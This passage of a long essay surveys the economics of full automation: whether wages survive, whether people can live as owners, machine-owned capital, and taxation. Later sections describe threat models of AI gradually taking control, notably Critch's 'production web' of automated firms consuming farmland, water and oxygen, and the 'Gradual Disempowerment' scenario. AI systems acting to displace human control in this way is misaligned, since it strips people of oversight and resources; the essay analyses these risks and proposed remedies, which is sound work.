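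He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. He guessed these figures rather than deriving them from the formula, but they allow for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer human workers.

### The case for good wages

Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than them at everything, because AI uses computing power and people don't. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same unit could produce $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer, so its owner uses it for engineering and the patient sees the human doctor. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* likewise argues that people are short of time, while AI is short of computing power.

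The example works only while the last available unit of computing can still earn $2,000. If owners keep adding chips, they will eventually run out of engineering work that pays that much and start using them for medicine. Smith answers that a richer society wants more of everything, so the value of the best uses keeps rising. He is right that this could leave people with jobs, but Restrepo's cap would still apply to their wages.

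Smith also concedes, though many of his critics miss it, that people need energy as well as AI does. If manufacturers could turn more energy into more computing indefinitely, he writes, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI. He thinks the rising cost of chip factories will probably limit computing before energy does, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He and Barnett therefore disagree more about which shortage would come first and what governments would do about it than about economics.

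Some customers also want a service because a person provides it. People still pay to watch human chess champions, for example, though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, describes such services, the "relational sector", as something that might stay scarce. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society reserves for people even after machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs would let wages keep growing.

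Human wages could survive even if workers received only a small share of a huge economy. If output grew tenfold and owners spent 5 percent of it on human services, workers would earn half of today's total output, close to what they earn now. In Hanson's model, wages grow with the economy if labour's share stops falling at 5 percent. If the share fell from 25 percent to 5 percent overnight, wages would drop by four-fifths and take five or six years of growth to recover.

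Few people can be chess champions, though, and the preference for a human may be weaker than people claim. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacks "the human touch". Jobs that depend on this preference also need customers with money, so they would survive best if many people owned shares in the machines and liked spending their income on one another's work.

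Cheaper goods are another reason for optimism. Machines could make medicine, clothes and entertainment so cheap that a small wage would buy a lot of them. The models with a single product already count this effect, because they measure wages in goods. But housing and food, which take up about a third and an eighth of American household spending, both depend on land, so they may not get as cheap. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run a company that aims to automate work, predict in *Life after work* (2025) that living standards will rise sharply while wages collapse, but their prediction relies on people having investments and other income.

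### The premise that decides

Trammell shows that full automation could raise or lower wages, depending on whether doubling all the labour and capital would double output and whether people and machines still make each other more productive.

| If labour and capital both double, output | People and machines still help each other | Machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
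| Doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Adding robots to an economy is much like adding people. A country whose population and factories both double doesn't become poorer unless it runs short of something like land. So your wage won't necessarily fall just because a robot can do your job for a few cents of electricity.

Trammell adds a possibility that the table leaves out, which is that investors may stop buying tools for people if machines that work alone become profitable faster. Wages could then fall even with no shortage of land. In the main model of Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), robots lower real wages at first and raise them later, but the rise can be generations away.

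If machines can do everything, Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about whether land, energy or another fixed resource becomes scarce while the machines are still multiplying. The smart-matter scenario favours Barnett, since its machines keep growing until they have used up the available sunlight and matter. Wages might be most at risk early on, when the machines can expand only on Earth. Once they can build in space, they would have far more sunlight and less reason to bid for farmland, unless they also had a use for the planet's mass.

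### Jobs in 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, while overall employment kept growing. *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 update, put the young workers' shortfall at 19 percent. AI may well be part of the reason, but a general slowdown in hiring, which affects beginners first, could also cause such a gap.

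These figures can't yet show whether wages would survive full automation, because people still do essential parts of nearly every job. Wages rise before they fall in both Hanson's model and Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, so good wages in 2026 fit the pessimistic models as well as the optimistic ones. A weak job market for beginners also fits both, since beginners might still retrain or find new kinds of work. A better test would be whether wages in an occupation settled near the cost of the computing that could replace its workers, once machines could do every task in it.

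## Whether people could live as owners and keep political control

Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum that people who can no longer earn a living might still live well on what they own. Once machines do nearly all the work, he wrote, the wealth of people who own land or machine-building businesses should grow about as fast as the economy, and even a small part of it would be enough to live on comfortably. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that everyone would have to retire, but people as a group would be rich and quickly get richer.

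Fast growth makes small holdings valuable. Suppose an owner's capital would double every year if she reinvested everything, but she spends enough that it doubles every 20 months instead. Her spending is then about 28 percent of her capital a year. If she starts with $10,000, she spends about $2,800 a year at first. After ten years she has $640,000 and spends about $177,000 a year.

Hanson expects machines to respect people's property because they would rely on the same courts and contracts to deal with one another. If they seized people's shares, they would weaken the rules that protect their own. He compares people to today's pensioners, whom younger workers could rob but don't. The economist Bryan Caplan was even more optimistic in his review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016). He wrote that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, they would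 be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and he thought the same of people in Hanson's future.

Shared law protects people, but powerful groups have sometimes upheld it among themselves while violating it in their dealings with others. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later, federal troops still forced most of the Cherokee to leave, and property law continued to protect the settlers who replaced them.

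Hanson's argument therefore depends on four conditions besides fast growth. People must own something at the start, and machines must not build up capital of their own that outgrows what people own. Governments must keep enforcing people's rights, and owners must be able to control whoever manages their property.

### People who start with nothing

People who own no wealth gain nothing when wealth doubles. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent own no shares. Many others own little except a home. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost the worst asset to hold in an automated economy, because nobody can use it to make chips, robots or energy.

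Trammell and Patel also expect the gap between rich and poor to keep growing. At present, as the rich accumulate capital, it loses some of its value, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Returns therefore fall and wages rise. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit unless something like a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because of this effect on wages, but would be right under full automation, since robots stay useful however many there are. Families that save more or earn better returns would then keep pulling further ahead.

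Poor countries usually catch up with rich ones by importing machines for their many workers to use. If machines don't need workers, this no longer works, and each country's income stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complained that he kept losing track of the argument's separate parts, such as how fast equipment wears out, whether investors get different returns, and who really pays a tax. The figures on who owns shares today are solid, but nobody knows whether the rich would keep getting better returns. Cheap AI advisers might give small savers the same opportunities, as Trammell and Patel themselves accept.

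The researcher Carl Shulman isn't worried about people who start with nothing. He points out in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that governments already redistribute a large share of what their countries produce. If output rose a hundredfold and that share stayed the same, people would on average be about a hundred times richer. He also thinks democracies would redistribute more than they do now. High taxes today discourage people from working and investing, but this harm would be small if machines did the work and most revenue came from auctioning natural resources.

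Governments could also give people capital instead of income. Norway has put its oil revenue into a public fund that now holds about $2 trillion, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a similar fund. A fund with a spending rule keeps people from selling their share too early. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them right away for very little.

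### When machines own capital

Trammell and Patel mostly assume that a human owns each machine. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that debates about AI and the economy often leave key assumptions unstated. Human ownership is one such assumption, and it makes an enormous difference.

Suppose people start with Caplan's 90 percent of all capital and independent machine owners start with 10 percent. People consume half of their output, so their capital doubles every 20 months. The machines reinvest all of their output, so their capital doubles every year.

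| Years | Human capital | Machine capital | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 720 | 320 | 69% |
| 10 | 5,760 | 10,240 | 36% |
| 20 | 368,640 | 10,485,760 | 3% |

After 20 years people own 3 percent of everything, but they have about 4,000 times as much as they started with. They could buy almost unlimited amounts of anything that factories make. But if the price of land rose in step with total wealth, their capital would buy only about a twenty-sixth as much land as before. They would be much safer if they already owned the land they needed and refused to sell it.

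Energy also limits the growth in this example. Total capital grows more than 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, but energy use can double only 13 times before it equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If energy use kept pace with capital, the machines would have to expand into space after about 16 years.

The result holds only if machines own capital. If people owned all of the machine companies, the human share would stay at 100 percent however fast the companies grew. The table would then show thrifty people overtaking people who spend more, the problem that worries Trammell and Patel.

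People could also avoid most of the loss by saving more. If they spent a tenth of their returns, their capital would double about every 13 months and they would still own 69 percent of the total after 20 years. At first they would spend a quarter of what they otherwise would, but they would catch up in less than seven years and be spending 16 times as much by the end. But families decide how much to save, and many would have good reasons to spend the money now.

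### Companies without human owners

Independent machine owners could be companies that own one another, or automated charities. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, explains why they might spread. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep, and his formula for that amount is, in simplified form,

retained earnings = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, wL is the wage bill, iK is what the firm pays to the households that own it or lend to it, δK is wear on its equipment, and g is tax. A firm that has no owners, or belongs only to other firms, can cut i to zero. It then grows faster than an otherwise equal rival that pays dividends to people.

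Pueyo, an ecologist, describes the human shareholders of such an economy as parasites. Parasites in nature often die young and survive as a species by breeding quickly, which shareholders can't do. He concludes that the rich would lose their position along with everyone else, and hopes this will persuade some of them to support his remedy, a smaller economy that rewards firms for serving the public rather than for growing.

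Ownerless firms are at a disadvantage today because they can't raise money by selling shares. This would matter much less if a firm could double in size every year using its own earnings. Pueyo's mechanism is therefore more plausible in a fully automated economy than in the present one. But he assumes governments that hardly interfere with markets, and one that did could ban ownerless firms.

Enforcing a ban would require tracing every asset through chains of companies to a living person or a public body. A milder law could extend the 5 percent spending rule for American foundations to ownerless firms, but Trammell and Patel think that rule would be almost meaningless at such high returns. In the example above, it would leave people with 9 percent of all capital after 20 years instead of 3 percent. To hold the human share steady, the machine owners would have to pay out about 28 percent of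 their assets every year.

### Minds that can copy themselves

Competition could also change what the owners and workers are like. In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined uploads that copy themselves and compete for resources. Humour, art, play and friendship take time, but evolution preserved them because they helped our ancestors attract partners and allies. Uploads that worked all day and bought any social skills they needed might do better than uploads that enjoyed themselves. He feared that even consciousness could disappear if it stopped being useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes his later name for such a world, "a Disneyland with no children".

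In Hanson's version, it is profitable to copy an em whenever it earns more than its hardware and electricity cost. Copies multiply until competition pushes wages down to those costs, so most ems return to subsistence, as most people lived before the Industrial Revolution. Ems that refuse to make copies on these terms soon become a tiny minority. Savings offer limited protection, because an em that splits into a thousand copies leaves each with a thousandth of its fortune. Hanson is less gloomy about this than Bostrom because he expects ems to remain recognisably human and to find their lives worth living.

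This kind of selection removes people who can't support themselves. Someone who owns a house and has a secure income doesn't have to compete, however inefficient she is, so the argument applies much less strongly to owners than to workers. The argument becomes strong again if the competitors can change or ignore the law.

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, such as a world government. It could support minds that live in ways we value by taxing those that do nothing but compete. But a singleton with bad aims would have no rival to restrain it, so this remedy could easily be worse than the problem.

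### Companies that nobody steers

People might keep their shares on paper and still lose control of what the companies do. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in a 2021 story about a "production web". Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It develops in this order:

1. Companies automate their management because automated rivals make decisions faster.
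2. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another, since people slow down a deal.
3. Together they come to cover mining, energy, construction and manufacturing, so they no longer need human workers or customers.
4. People suspect that something is wrong but can't agree on when to slow the companies down, or by how much.
5. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't. In the 2021 story, these include farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

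No company in the story is trying to hurt anyone, and the companies' human directors may be getting richer until quite late. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040. That estimate is his personal judgement and doesn't come from a model.

The story is weakest at the fourth step. Directors and shareholders depend on the same air as everyone else, and governments have stopped profitable industries from doing worldwide harm before. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were fairly cheap. Governments have been much less successful at limiting carbon dioxide, which comes from nearly every industry, and an automated economy would be more like that.

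Owners have lost power gradually before. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who held most of the country's wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but lost their dominance to industrialists. Many of their families stayed rich for generations, though, so the example is a precedent only for losing influence.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen to humanity as a whole. They say economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot work without people. Companies need staff and customers, armies need soldiers who will obey, and an ideology that kills all its believers cannot survive. If AI took over these roles, people would lose influence they had never needed to think about. Nobody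 would have to plan this, because each manager or official would have an ordinary reason to replace a person with a cheaper machine.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but have less and less influence over the economy, like the refugees in *Accelerando* who live outside Economics 2.0. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because machines outbid them. The dilution example starts as relative disempowerment but could become absolute for anyone who has to buy or rent land.

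Other institutions might not correct the problem, because those with influence in one can use it to gain influence in the rest. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and change public opinion. Fixing one institution can also put more strain on another. If the state taxes machine companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. This is the best objection to Shulman's answer on poverty, which is sound only as long as the state answers to its citizens.

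*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable and widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in this sequence, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met.

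Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem first, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. They also propose restricting what AI systems can own, taxing the revenue they produce, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. Each restriction costs money, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

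### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in this scenario hardly react. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but he says they all make the danger worse and none involves people noticing it and fighting back. He regards this as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

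Jedlička expects serious conflict before AI can do everything. People act on what they believe is coming, just as savers who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing their place could lead people to organise, strike or vote for bans long before machines could replace them. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruption may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from AI itself.

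Jedlička is right that a smooth decline with no resistance is unlikely, but conflict need not end in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that the pressures would make this harder over time. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so people who want to resist have the most power early, when the danger is hardest to prove. Unrest could also lead governments to automate their police sooner. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of disempowerment, but not to expect safety.

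### States that don't need their citizens

Whether people can keep what they own depends above all on governments. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Governments that live on oil or mineral income often neglect their people, because that income doesn't depend on healthy, educated taxpayers. Economists call this the resource curse. AI that did all the work would put every government and large company in the same position. Binder thinks full automation could turn every state into a petrostate. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the curse describes incentives, which governments might not follow.

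In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse argues that individual rights grew out of a complex division of labour in which society needed each person's work, an idea he takes from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. He gives the Democratic Republic of the Congo as an example of what happens otherwise, since most of its people are very poor despite its enormous mineral wealth. But Congo's poverty also has a lot to do with colonial rule, dictatorship and war. His claim that democracy is impossible where labour is cheap is too strong, since India has been a democracy for most of the time since 1947, with very cheap labour.

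Shulman points to Norway and Alaska, which share their oil money widely, whereas elites elsewhere steal it. Norway was a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large unearned income. Researchers disagree about how strong the resource curse is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied records going back to 1800 and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil has hindered democracy since the 1970s, when governments took more of the profits.

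But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms, and to pay a large part of its taxes. No country has ever been able to run with almost none of its citizens working, so evidence from oil states can't settle what would happen in a country that could.

Norway also doesn't have to compete for survival with countries that spend less on their people. In an industrial explosion, a state whose citizens consumed half of its output would double its industry every 20 months, and a rival that gave its citizens nothing could double every year. If they started equal, the rival would have 16 times as much industry after ten years. Binder notes that industrial capacity would translate directly into weapons, and a state could then fight with hardly any soldiers. Generous states would need either a large head start or an agreement that their rivals couldn't break.

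To keep citizens powerful, *The Intelligence Curse* recommends stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful. Trammell and Patel think trying to preserve the need for human labour forever is hopeless. They suggest that people could have power for other reasons, since a group that can do enough damage can also demand a say. They compare this to fitness, which used to come from physical work and now has to come from the gym. Their reasoning is sound, but spreading the ability to do damage would be dangerous, and a government with good surveillance might be able to take it away.

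Shulman's suggestion seems safer. Whoever designs an automated police force has to decide whose orders it follows, and could make it answer to a parliament or the electorate as well as to the president. Such a design, good or bad, might last a long time. A president who got the design he wanted could keep power without any officer's loyalty, so people would have to choose the design while human police and soldiers could still refuse to enforce a bad one. Shulman adds that the freedom to emigrate would protect people even from regimes that had no other reason to treat them well.

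### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich. A country that acts alone would drive investors away. Suppose two countries hold equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country would take about a decade to have twice as much capital as the other. At a return of 100 percent, it would take less than a year. Fully automated factories could also be built almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

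Even a worldwide tax would slow growth, since investors would have less to reinvest. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains why economic theory gives little help in choosing a rate. The best tax on capital is zero before anyone has saved, because a tax would discourage saving, but 100 percent once everyone has finished saving, because a tax can't change decisions that people have already made. Real governments are always somewhere between these two points.

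Land is attractive to tax because it can't be moved and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. But only about 5 percent of the world's income comes from natural resources, which limits how much a government could raise by taxing them. That share would probably rise if machines began to run short of sites for solar panels. Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves, so an inheritance tax would discourage less saving.

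States that want a share of the proceeds may have their best chance to bargain before the machines exist. Shulman notes that the Netherlands, through ASML, supplies equipment that American AI companies can't do without. He thinks such countries should ask now for assurances, perhaps in a treaty, that the leading power won't claim the oceans and space for itself. If the Earth's ability to shed heat became the limit on industry, governments could allocate the right to produce heat according to population. Even a country without factories would then have something valuable to sell.

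Trammell and Patel worry that no government could tax capital in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft it registers, so it could still tax them. But many shipowners already register their ships in countries with low taxes and light rules, and the owners of a Dyson swarm could do the same.
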